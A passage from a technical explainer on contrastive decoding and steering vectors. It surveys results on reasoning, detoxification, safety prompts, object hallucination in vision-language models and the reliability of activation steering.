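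At β = 0.5, the right word in the last example scores 0.85 and the wrong one about 0.14. For the three tokens in the table, the formula gives 74.3%, 25.4% and 0.3%, even without the constraint. The code fragment overtakes the sensible word only when β exceeds about 3. As β grows without limit, the choice becomes the same as under the original score.

O'Brien and Lewis applied the method to reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it raised LLaMA-65B's accuracy from 51.0% to 57.7% at β = 0.25, slightly above GPT-3.5, a leading model at the time. At β = 1, accuracy fell to 44.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the score rose from 84.2% to 88.0%.

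The gains on maths depended on the model writing out its reasoning. In a manual check of 100 problems, contrastive decoding slightly reduced missing steps and misunderstandings but raised arithmetic mistakes from 4% to 8%. It also made the model copy less from the question. Recall of facts got slightly worse, with accuracy on the trivia test TriviaQA falling from 72.2% to 69.9%. These results come from 2023 models without instruction tuning, and O'Brien and Lewis noted that larger, tuned models still needed testing.

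The constraint alone doesn't explain the improvement. Greedy decoding picks the top token at each step, so removing unlikely tokens changes nothing unless a contrast also reorders the rest. O'Brien and Lewis tested the constraint alone with random sampling and a majority vote over several answers, and found no significant benefit. However, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributes the gains in free-form descriptions from vision-language models to the constraint.

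More recent methods often apply the contrast only where the model is uncertain, as *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) does for reasoning. This saves computation and avoids disturbing obvious tokens, like the end of "unicorn", but the gains can be small. One such method, MTI, uses a negative prompt only at uncertain tokens. *LoopCD* (2026) reports MTI's results on a model that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. Accuracy rose from 33.2% to 33.5% on GSM8K and from 13.6% to 15.2% on the harder MATH-500, while generation slowed to 93% of its normal speed.

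### Choosing the weak model

The weak model determines what the contrast removes. If it is identical to the strong model, the two predictions cancel and the contrast doesn't favor any token. If it gives every token the same probability, subtracting its predictions doesn't change the ranking, so the method chooses the text that is most probable under the strong model. Among the GPT-2 models, Li and colleagues got the best results by pairing the largest with the smallest. A much simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous two, worked less well because its mistakes didn't resemble the strong model's.

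Contrastive decoding can also reduce accuracy if the weak model is too capable. With LLaMA-65B as the strong model, O'Brien and Lewis found that using a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model as the weak model lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 49.9%, while using a checkpoint from 10% of the way through its training raised accuracy to 57.0%. The checkpoint had presumably learned basic language but little reasoning, so subtracting its predictions preserved more of the strong model's reasoning.

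The method failed at summarisation for a related reason. Li and colleagues found that subtracting a small summarisation model gave worse summaries than using the strong model alone. The small model's most probable summaries were already good, so the contrast steered the strong model away from good answers.

To improve factual accuracy, DoLa takes its weak predictions from earlier layers of the strong model itself. *PruneCD* (2025) finds that these predictions often give nearly equal probability to every token, so subtracting them has little effect and doesn't correct false answers. It instead removes some of the model's layers to make a weaker copy whose predictions are still informative. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes other ways to weaken a model, including randomly switching off parts of it and storing its numbers less precisely. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text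 Generation* (2025) uses several weak models because one may not capture every fault.

The two models can also differ in training instead of size. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) subtracts a model's predictions before instruction tuning from its predictions afterwards. Most of the general knowledge is shared and cancels out, so the difference mainly reflects the ability to follow instructions.

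Both models have to run at every step, but a small weak model adds little computation, about 3% in O'Brien and Lewis's main setup. *LightReasoner* (2025) points out that the method needs a large gap in ability between the models, which often means finding two of very different sizes. To save time, *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) uses a lightweight model to propose several tokens at once, then checks them in parallel.

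### Contrasting two prompts

Running one model with two prompts removes the need for a second model, and a user can write both descriptions, as with negative prompts for images. Unlike an image model, a language model needs no special training to make predictions without a prompt.

Sanchez and colleagues tested this on the chatbot GPT4All. The wanted condition was a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for, for example, a sad response. The negative condition was the default system prompt, which asked for an appropriate response. The prompts were otherwise identical, so the contrast isolated "sad".

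At strength 3, people judged that the steered answer followed the system prompt better in 75% of comparisons. The answer's relevance to the user's question was unchanged at that strength but declined from strength 4 upward. The 611 votes covered six strengths, so each figure is based on roughly 100 votes.

Stronger guidance also makes outputs less varied. With a small code-writing model, a guidance strength of 1.1 raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 11.0% to 11.8% but lowered the share solved at least once in 100 attempts from 22.0% to 20.1%.

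For safety, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, reversed the system prompt. The wanted prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant that avoids harmful content, and the unwanted one describes an unhelpful, dishonest assistant that produces it. At each step, the method chooses the token with the highest value of

$$s_{\text{wanted}} - \alpha\,s_{\text{unwanted}}$$

In this formula, α is the strength, not the plausibility threshold. For α below 1, dividing by 1 − α gives O'Brien and Lewis's formula with β = α/(1 − α) and doesn't change the ranking of tokens. The best settings, 0.5 for written answers and 0.7 for multiple-choice questions, correspond to β values of 1 and about 2.3. At α = 1, only the ratio of probabilities matters. Above 1, the formula penalises tokens for being probable under the wanted prompt, and Zhong and colleagues found that performance had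 dropped at 1.1.

They also compared several negative prompts on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model. On CValues, a test of safe and responsible answers, a carefully written reversal raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. A nonsense prompt about a pineapple-scented juggler raised it to 71.7%, so most of the gain on this test didn't require a description of harmful behaviour. Subtracting any sufficiently different prompt may produce much of the gain, because it amplifies the effect of the wanted prompt. On the broader SafetyBench, the written reversal raised English accuracy only from 60.2% to 60.7%, while the nonsense prompt lowered it to 59.6% and an empty prompt to 55.1%.

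*Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) replaces the written prompts with two learned ones. It tunes one to encourage refusals and the other to encourage harmful answers, then contrasts them. Tuning takes only minutes but requires example data, so a written description is no longer enough.

Prompt contrasts help less when training has already taught the model the wanted behaviour. Zhong and colleagues' method raised the CValues score of Qwen-chat-7B, already trained on human preferences, only from 89.19% to 89.25%. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, where they used the input without its system prompt as the negative and added a plausibility constraint. The contrast helped Llama 3.1 8B Instruct follow its system prompts better, but it added little or nothing after DPO training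 on the same kind of task. Mu and colleagues suggest that the contrast may amplify the model's existing mechanisms for following system prompts.

### Contrasting with a model trained on toxic text

When a prompt doesn't bring out the unwanted behaviour strongly enough, developers can train a model to show it. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, did this before contrastive decoding had its name. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 toxic online comments (the anti-expert) and another on 1.4 million non-toxic comments (the expert). A third, unmodified model supplies the base:

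$$s_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{expert}} - s_{\text{anti-expert}})$$

Here α is again the strength. The method first discards tokens that have low probability under the base model, which serves the same purpose as the plausibility constraint. The table shows how often an automatic classifier labeled at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt as toxic. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under another language model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

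| Method | Toxic at least once | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 41 |
| Base model minus anti-expert | 19.1% | 52 |
| Expert minus anti-expert | 12.8% | 32 |

The third row uses the same formula as O'Brien and Lewis, with the toxic model as the weak one. It removes much of the toxicity but makes the text less fluent and more repetitive. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a less effective contrast. The anti-expert learned the style of online comments as well as their toxicity, so subtracting it from a general model removes both. When an expert trained on the same kind of comments is included, the shared style largely cancels out.

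Liu and colleagues' sentiment experiments show even more clearly why the toward signal matters. They took prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively and tried to get positive continuations. Subtracting a model trained on negative film reviews succeeded only 4% of the time. Adding one trained on positive reviews raised this to 36%. As with "dark" and "bright" in images, moving away from negative text does not necessarily produce positive text.

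With only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, the method matched the best earlier one. It also cut the toxicity rate of the smallest GPT-3 model from 51.5% to 11.1%, although the developers could see only that model's top 100 token probabilities. The difference was smaller in human ratings than in the classifier's scores. Raters judged the steered text less toxic than ordinary GPT-2 text only 10 percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic.

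Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much weaker effects in *Detoxification for LLM*. They used prompts about social groups, many of them hateful, and a different classifier. DExperts lowered the toxicity rate from 54% to 48% on GPT2-XL, from 59% to 45% on LLaMA2-7B and from 59% to 29% on Falcon-7B.

Shao and colleagues instead use contrastive decoding to clean the training data. A Qwen model rewrites hateful text with instructions to keep the meaning, while a small toxic model, trained on hate speech, provides the predictions to steer away from. Their method lowers the logits only of tokens that the toxic model scores higher than the base model does. It does not directly boost tokens that the toxic model scores low, so the code fragment in the earlier example could not be chosen for that reason. The strength of the steering also changes at each step according to how much the two models'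 predictions differ.

Further training on the rewritten text cut the toxicity rate of GPT2-XL to 18% and that of LLaMA2-7B to 16%. Much of this reduction came from the contrast. In a simpler setup with GPT2-XL, rewriting by instruction alone gave a toxicity rate of 48%, and adding the contrast lowered it to 26%. The full method also made the writing less fluent and less varied. On LLaMA2-7B, perplexity rose from 7 to 18, and the variety of three-word phrases fell by about half.

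The benefit also depended on the model doing the rewriting. The contrast clearly helped a 3-billion-parameter model, but it had almost no effect with a 7-billion-parameter model, which removed about as much toxicity by following the instruction alone. It also slightly lowered the quality of the larger model's text.

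## Contrastive decoding against hallucinated objects

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Its image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors called image tokens, which a language model processes together with the question. Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, an error called object hallucination. Several methods corrupt the model's input to make it hallucinate more, then subtract the resulting predictions from the normal ones. This can work as intended only if the subtracted predictions contain the hallucinations, which researchers can test directly.

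### Three ways to corrupt the input

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces hallucinations to two biases from training. The language model learned from text that bananas are yellow, and the training images often show certain objects together, so a dining table makes the word "fork" more likely. When Leng and colleagues added noise to a picture containing a black banana, the probability of "black" fell and the model favoured "yellow" and "green".

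Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) subtracts the model's predictions for a noisy copy of the image from its predictions for the original. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) leaves the image unchanged and subtracts the predictions the model makes when given a misleading instruction. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used prefixes such as "You are a confused object detector" and found that they made the model name more objects that weren't in the image.

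Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, argue that adding noise to the whole image produces untargeted errors. Their method (SID) lets the model process the full image in its first few layers, then keeps only the 10% of image tokens that receive the least attention. For a question about a cup in the foreground, the remaining tokens are mostly background. The corrupted run should then name plausible objects that aren't in the image.

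All three methods otherwise follow the contrastive decoding recipe, including the plausibility constraint, with the corrupted run in place of the weak model.

### More "yes" answers

The main evidence for these methods comes from POPE, a test with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions, and the other half are about objects that are not in the image. These absent objects are arbitrary in the random version of the test, while in the adversarial version they are objects that often appear alongside those in the image.

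Leng and colleagues reported that VCD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, from 79.0% to 80.9% on adversarial questions about COCO, a large photo collection. The model recognised 83% of the objects present, up from 73%, but the share of its "yes" answers that were correct fell from 83% to 79%. A model that simply answered "yes" more often would show the same pattern.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested this explanation on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, using greedy decoding. They built two sham methods that use no contrast. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and the other changes "no" to "yes" whenever their probabilities are close. The table compares them on random questions about COCO photographs and adversarial questions about another collection, GQA.

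| Method | COCO "yes" | GQA "yes" | COCO accuracy | GQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 39.2% | 54.0% | 87.1% | 80.9% |
| VCD | 46.4% | 63.3% | 88.6% | 78.0% |
| SID | 42.3% | 57.8% | 87.9% | 79.9% |
| Sham: prompt for "yes" | 40.2% | 55.9% | 87.6% | 80.5% |
| Sham: change close calls | 44.2% | 65.9% | 89.6% | 76.4% |

The model answered "yes" too rarely on the COCO questions, so answering "yes" more often raised its accuracy. It already answered "yes" too often on the GQA questions, and every method lowered its accuracy there.

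The shift happens because the corrupted input mostly produces "no". Given only the noisy image, the model answered "yes" to 28.2% of the COCO questions and 41.3% of the GQA questions. Suppose the logit for "no" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "yes" with the clear image, and 2 higher with the noisy one. At strength 1, the contrast adds the difference of 1.5 to the "yes" side, so "yes" now leads by 1, whether or not the object is in the image.

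Yin and colleagues argue that adding noise to an image hides objects instead of making the model hallucinate them. They asked a model how many uncut fruits a picture showed, and it wrongly answered four. As they added noise, the answer fell to three, then two, then zero. VCD still answered four, because the noisy predictions it subtracted didn't contain the error.

The sham methods show that a method can gain this much on POPE without using the image better. Equal scores alone wouldn't prove that VCD works the same way, but VCD's opposite effects on the two sets of questions are what a general shift toward "yes" would produce.

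The plausibility constraint explains another part of the reported gains. The original VCD experiments sampled answers according to their probabilities. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling gives the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The constraint removes "yes", because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, and leaves only "no", which greedy decoding would also choose.

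On adversarial GQA questions, the constraint alone raised sampling accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, while the three contrastive methods, which also use the constraint, reached 75.8% to 76.4%. On random GQA questions, VCD reached 86.6% and the constraint alone reached 85.4%. VCD also brought the share of "yes" answers closer to half on these questions, which may account for the gap.

The constraint can also explain VCD's gain on InstructBLIP, another open model, which extra "yes" answers can't explain. Leng and colleagues found that VCD mainly reduced the model's false "yes" answers, and accuracy on random COCO questions rose from 80.7% to 84.5%. However, they compared VCD with random sampling. Huo and colleagues, averaging over three photo collections, measured 84.6% for InstructBLIP with greedy decoding alone and 84.5% with VCD added.

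### Measuring the contrast inside the model

Yin and colleagues looked only at the model's answers. Bendre and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined what the contrast does at each layer. They used the logit lens, a technique that passes a middle layer's activations through the model's final output step, as if the model stopped there. Subtracting the "no" logit from the "yes" logit gives a margin $m_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, and the contrast is the difference between the clean and corrupted runs:

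$$\Delta_\ell = m_\ell^{\text{clean}} - m_\ell^{\text{corrupted}}$$

A positive value pushes the answer toward "yes". To remove hallucinations, the contrast should push false "yes" answers toward "no" and leave correct ones unchanged.

Bendre and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs. About 260 of its "yes" answers were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. The AUC in the table is the chance that the contrast pushes a randomly chosen hallucination further from "yes" than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUC of 0.5 means that the contrast separates the two no better than chance.

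| Method | AUC | Average push on hallucinations | Average push on correct answers | Hallucinations pushed toward "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's AUC is statistically indistinguishable from chance. ICD pushes in the right direction, but only by 0.17, which rarely changes an answer because the typical margin is 3.16. SID favours correct answers by about 1.5, a real difference, but it still pushes most hallucinations further toward "yes".

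Whether an answer was a hallucination explained less than 1% of the variation in VCD's contrast at every layer, and less than 3% for ICD and SID. These percentages make SID look weaker than it is, because only about 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinations. At that rate, if the pushes for hallucinated and correct answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.69 would correspond to about 3% of the variation, and an AUC of 0.89 to about 16%.

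The model has the information that the contrast lacks. By layer 8 of 32, a simple classifier could tell from the clean run's activations whether the object was present. But subtraction cancels whatever the clean and corrupted runs share, and the corrupted runs retain much of this information, especially with ICD, which leaves the image untouched.

Bendre and colleagues also checked that their test could detect a useful contrast. They built an artificial contrast that pushed toward "no" when the object was probably absent, and it scored about 0.89. As another control, they replaced the contrast with the same number for every question. The best number gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.0% for VCD and ICD, and 85.9% for SID. They chose that number using the same questions, which favours it slightly. However, replacing VCD's contrast with its own average, which didn't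 require choosing a number, also raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5%, so VCD's variation from question to question made the answers worse for this model and test.

### Captions and random noise

Captioning is a harder test because answering "yes" more often can't improve the results. Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO photographs. The table shows the percentage of captions that mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the photograph. VCD and SID used random sampling with the plausibility constraint.

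| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the constraint | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on every model. Adding a contrast to the constraint made hallucinations more common in five of the six cases, the exception being SID on LLaVA-1.5. At its usual setting, the constraint makes sampling only partly greedy, because its low threshold leaves several possible next words in a caption. Still, on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the constraint gave almost all the benefit of greedy decoding.

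Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrast with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and kept the constraint. With noise in place of VCD's contrast, 51.4% of captions contained hallucinations, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. For SID, the figures were 51.5% with noise and 51.8% with its own contrast. VCD's contrast was worse than noise in these captions, and SID's was no better. The researchers ran this control only on LLaVA-1.5 and didn't include ICD.

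They also recorded how the contrast changed the logits of objects among the ten most likely next tokens. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, it either raised the logits of most real and most hallucinated objects or lowered most of both. They conclude that the contrast doesn't distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones.

That conclusion is too strong, because probabilities depend only on differences between logits. A hallucinated object becomes less likely relative to a real one if its logit rises by less. With SID, the average logit change was higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones on all three models (1.08 versus 0.43 on InternVL3). These averages combine different captions and positions, so they don't show which object would be more likely at a particular step.

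### Variants that do better

In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 pictures, each with a list of five objects, only one of which was present. They measured whether the contrast raised the present object's logit by more than it raised the absent objects' logits on average, before any constraint applied. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which scored 71.1% without a contrast.

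| Method | Contrast favours the present object | Accuracy at strength 1 | Accuracy at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD failed here too, and increasing its strength made it worse. ICD's effect depended on the model, and it lowered accuracy on both sizes of InstructBLIP. SID and AvisC improved accuracy on all four models, two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. At strength 1, SID corrected 288 answers but made 81 correct answers wrong, which helps explain why a higher strength reduced its accuracy.

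AvisC builds its corrupted run from the image tokens that receive unusually high attention, which is nearly the opposite of SID's choice. Both methods help, which casts doubt on Huo and colleagues' explanation that the least important tokens are the ones that bring out hallucinations.

These results show that some contrasts favour objects in the picture, but not necessarily that they correct the model's biases. Chen and colleagues sampled the answers at random, so a contrast that only made the model more confident in its first choice would also raise accuracy. It would favour the present object whenever that choice was already right. Comparing the methods with greedy decoding would separate the two explanations.

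The evidence on SID under greedy decoding is mixed. On adversarial COCO questions with LLaVA-1.5, Huo and colleagues report that SID raised the score from 79.3% to 83.3%. Yin and colleagues found that it lowered the score from 83.6% to 82.3% on the same kind of questions, so the two studies differ mostly in their greedy baseline.

Removing the image altogether measures the language model's prior more directly. *BTS* (Shin, 2026) used greedy decoding throughout and compared answers question by question. Suppose the model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40% with the image, but "yes" 80% and "no" 20% without it. "Yes" is ahead, although the image made it less likely. At strength 1, the contrast multiplies each probability with the image by its ratio to the probability without the image. This gives 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 for "yes" and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for "no", so the answer changes to "no".

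On adversarial POPE questions, subtracting the predictions made without the image raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 83.6% to 84.5%, while subtracting the predictions for a noisy image lowered it to 80.7%. Across three LLaVA models and three types of question, subtracting the no-image predictions never reduced accuracy, and the improvement was statistically significant in four of the nine cases. Near-greedy sampling can't explain these gains, but a better balance of "yes" and "no" answers might.

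The ratio also helped identify mistakes. Ranking the 7-billion-parameter model's answers by how much the image had raised their probability separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.81. This isn't directly comparable with VCD's 0.523, which covers only "yes" answers. In the same model's captions, however, removing the image didn't reduce hallucinations, and one of the two standard measures got significantly worse.

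## Steering vectors built from paired prompts

A steering vector changes a language model's activations at one layer while the model is computing its predictions, whereas contrastive decoding adjusts the predictions afterward.

### From pairs to a vector

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example of a prompt pair for impatience. The question offers a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars right now. The positive prompt ends with "B" already filled in as the answer, and the negative prompt ends with "A". Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model with 32 layers, processes both. At the answer letter, the program records the output of layer 13, a list of 4,096 numbers, and subtracts the negative list from the positive one. It does this for 250 questions and averages the differences:

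$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Later, while the model answers a new question, the program adds the vector at the same layer for every token the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive strength α pushes the model toward impatience and a negative one toward patience.

The two prompts in a pair differ only in their last letter, so most of what the model computes about the question cancels out, but the difference between the letters themselves remains. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore randomise which letter stands for the behaviour, so that this difference should average out over many questions.

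Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced this method, called Contrastive Activation Addition, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of a hallucinated answer was 0.54 without steering, 0.78 with the vector added and 0.42 with it subtracted. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, changed little, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Steering worked best near the middle of the network. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a vector recorded at layer 13 also worked when applied at earlier layers but lost most of its effect around layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the information by then. Large steering strengths made the text worse.

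### Other ways to build and apply the vector

An earlier method, Activation Addition, needs only one pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) pad the prompts "Love" and "Hate" to the same length and subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". They add the result only at the first few token positions of the user's prompt. With GPT-2 XL, a vector made from "weddings" and a blank prompt raised the share of outputs containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. The effect on toxicity was smaller. The average toxicity score of OPT, another open model, fell from 0.134 to 0.112, and its text became less fluent.

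A vector built from one pair of prompts is quick to try, but along with the concept it captures any other difference between the prompts, such as length or format, as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out. Panickssery and colleagues average over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) also uses many pairs but replaces the average difference with the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most.

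*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) steers a model through its attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers built 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from 817 questions, using both true and false answers, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the output of each head in LLaMA-7B. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best one classified 83.3% of answers correctly. The method shifts only the heads with the most accurate probes. It moves each head's output along that head's own "truthful" direction, by a chosen strength multiplied by the usual spread of the head's activations in that direction.

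This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. TruthfulQA counts answers such as "I have no comment" as truthful, so Li and colleagues also scored how informative the answers were, and they reported a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. They also found that a second probe, restricted to directions at right angles to the first, still beat chance, so one direction didn't hold everything the head encoded about truth.

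### Comparing the directions

Im and Li compared three of these directions at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat in a two-option test. The table gives the share of questions on which the model chose the answer showing the behaviour, averaged over all seven behaviours.

| Direction | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 75% | 18% |
| Principal component of differences | 53% | 41% |
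| Classifier | 57% | 28% |

The average difference between paired activations is the fixed vector that, when added to the negative activations, minimises their mean squared distance from their positive partners. Minimising this distance does not guarantee the best behaviour.

The principal component can miss the target entirely because the standard calculation begins by subtracting the average difference, which is the vector wanted here. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the subtraction would leave nothing, and there would be no first component. Skipping that step, or shuffling the order within each pair, would recover the shared direction apart from its sign. The comparison therefore counts only against the standard version of the method.

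The classifier's direction was similar to the average difference, but its vector was much shorter. In free-form answers rated by GPT-4, the classifier's vector beat the average difference on three of the seven behaviours. Im and Li applied the vector to the layer's whole output, so they did not test the selection of attention heads that defines Inference-Time Intervention. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering heads changed sycophancy more consistently than steering the whole output.

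Im and Li then looked only at questions where the unsteered model already favoured the intended answer. Adding the average difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. The vector still improved results overall because it corrected so many of the other answers.

### Subtracting a trait and removing it

A fixed steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, however much of the trait is already there. Suppose a unit vector represents flattery. Subtracting it from an activation with a flattery component of 0.2 leaves −0.8, which may represent the opposite trait, such as harsh criticism. Subtracting it from an activation with a flattery component of 3 still leaves 2.

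Removing the trait requires a different operation, called projecting out the direction. It measures how much of the direction $\hat v$ an activation contains and subtracts exactly that amount:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

After projection, both activations have a component of 0 along the steering vector. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) lists projection as a way to change a model's representations. Projection subtracts the vector with a strength that depends on the input, much as some image methods scale a negative prompt according to how strongly the concept is present.

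Subtracting a steering vector built from paired prompts is meant to push the model toward the opposite of the concept. The negative example for impatience is a decision to wait, so subtracting the impatience vector promotes waiting rather than indifference to time. This is useful if a developer wants a patient model, but subtracting a flattery vector could make the model more critical, which a developer who only wants less flattery may not want.

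Projection sets an activation's component along the direction to 0, which may not be neutral. If patient answers average 5 along the direction and impatient ones average 7, the neutral point is 6, and 0 is far from both groups. Braun's coordinates avoid this problem by measuring from the midpoint $\mu$ between the two averages. Subtracting $((h-\mu)\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$ from the activation $h$ would remove the trait relative to that midpoint.

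In these coordinates, the average negative example sits at −1 and the average positive example at +1, so adding the steering vector once moves an activation by 2. This moves an activation at −1 to +1, as intended, but it also moves one at +1 to +3, well beyond the typical positive example. That may partly explain why steering harmed answers that were already right.

Projection also discards information, so later layers can no longer use that direction to distinguish flattery from criticism, even when the task is to recognise flattery in someone else's writing. Other directions may still encode the trait, as the second truthfulness probe suggests.

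### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average can still backfire on some inputs. Tan and colleagues studied 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they calculated the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the differences. The slope, which they call steerability, should be positive because a higher strength should favour the behaviour.

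In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions. A vector with no consistent effect would also produce a rate near half, so the rate alone doesn't prove a systematic failure. But the least responsive datasets often split into two clusters, and in some of them one cluster clearly moved opposite to the intended direction.

Part of the split came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when "A" stood for the behaviour, others when "B" did, and "Yes" and "No" answers showed similar effects. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words when building the vectors, but this only stops the average from favouring one answer over the other. It doesn't make the model equally responsive to both.

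The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models. Vectors mostly still worked after the researchers added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompt, but less well on average, especially in Qwen.

Braun found similar failures in 36 of these datasets, testing Llama 2 7B Chat on 500 questions from each. Depending on the dataset, steering shifted the model away from the intended answer on between 3% and 50% of questions.

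### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun's explanation is that the average represents the individual pairs well when their differences all point in roughly the same direction, because otherwise the differences partly cancel. Braun measured this alignment by the cosine similarity between each difference and the average, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Datasets with higher alignment had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering shifted the model's answer the wrong way.

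The lengths of the vectors show how much the individual differences cancel when averaged. In the most steerable datasets, an individual difference was typically about twice as long as the average vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had equal length, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities of about 0.5 and below 0.25. A shorter vector also changes the model's activations less at the same steering strength, which could account for some of the weaker effects, but not for the larger share of questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

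A second predictor was how well the positive and negative activations separated along the steering direction, measured as the gap between their averages divided by their spread.

Braun also tried to improve the vectors by adding instructions and worked examples to the training prompts, testing seven prompt types in all. Some of the new prompts produced much higher agreement, but none steered reliably better, and 29% to 43% of test questions still moved the wrong way. Agreement predicts which behaviours are steerable, but raising it doesn't necessarily make a behaviour easier to steer. When all the positive prompts contain similar instructions, those instructions may cause some of the agreement.

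Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search for predictors to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\text{total variance of positives} + \text{total variance of negatives}}$$

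Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation. Controlling for either the dataset or the layer lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.74. Agreement between pairs correlated with steerability almost as strongly.

To see why, they built artificial activations from a known concept direction mixed with other features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the average difference matched the true direction. This supports the view that steering fails when the pairs don't recover the right direction. However, they built the artificial data on the assumption that such a direction exists, and all the tests on real models used multiple-choice questions.

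In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used Braun's measure of separation to choose which layers to steer. Across three models and five behaviours, trying only the three layers with the best separation recovered a median of 97% of the improvement available from searching 22 layers, with 15 test runs instead of 110. In free-form text, the median was 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the activations, but an answer's position along the steering direction did not reliably predict whether steering had worked on that answer.

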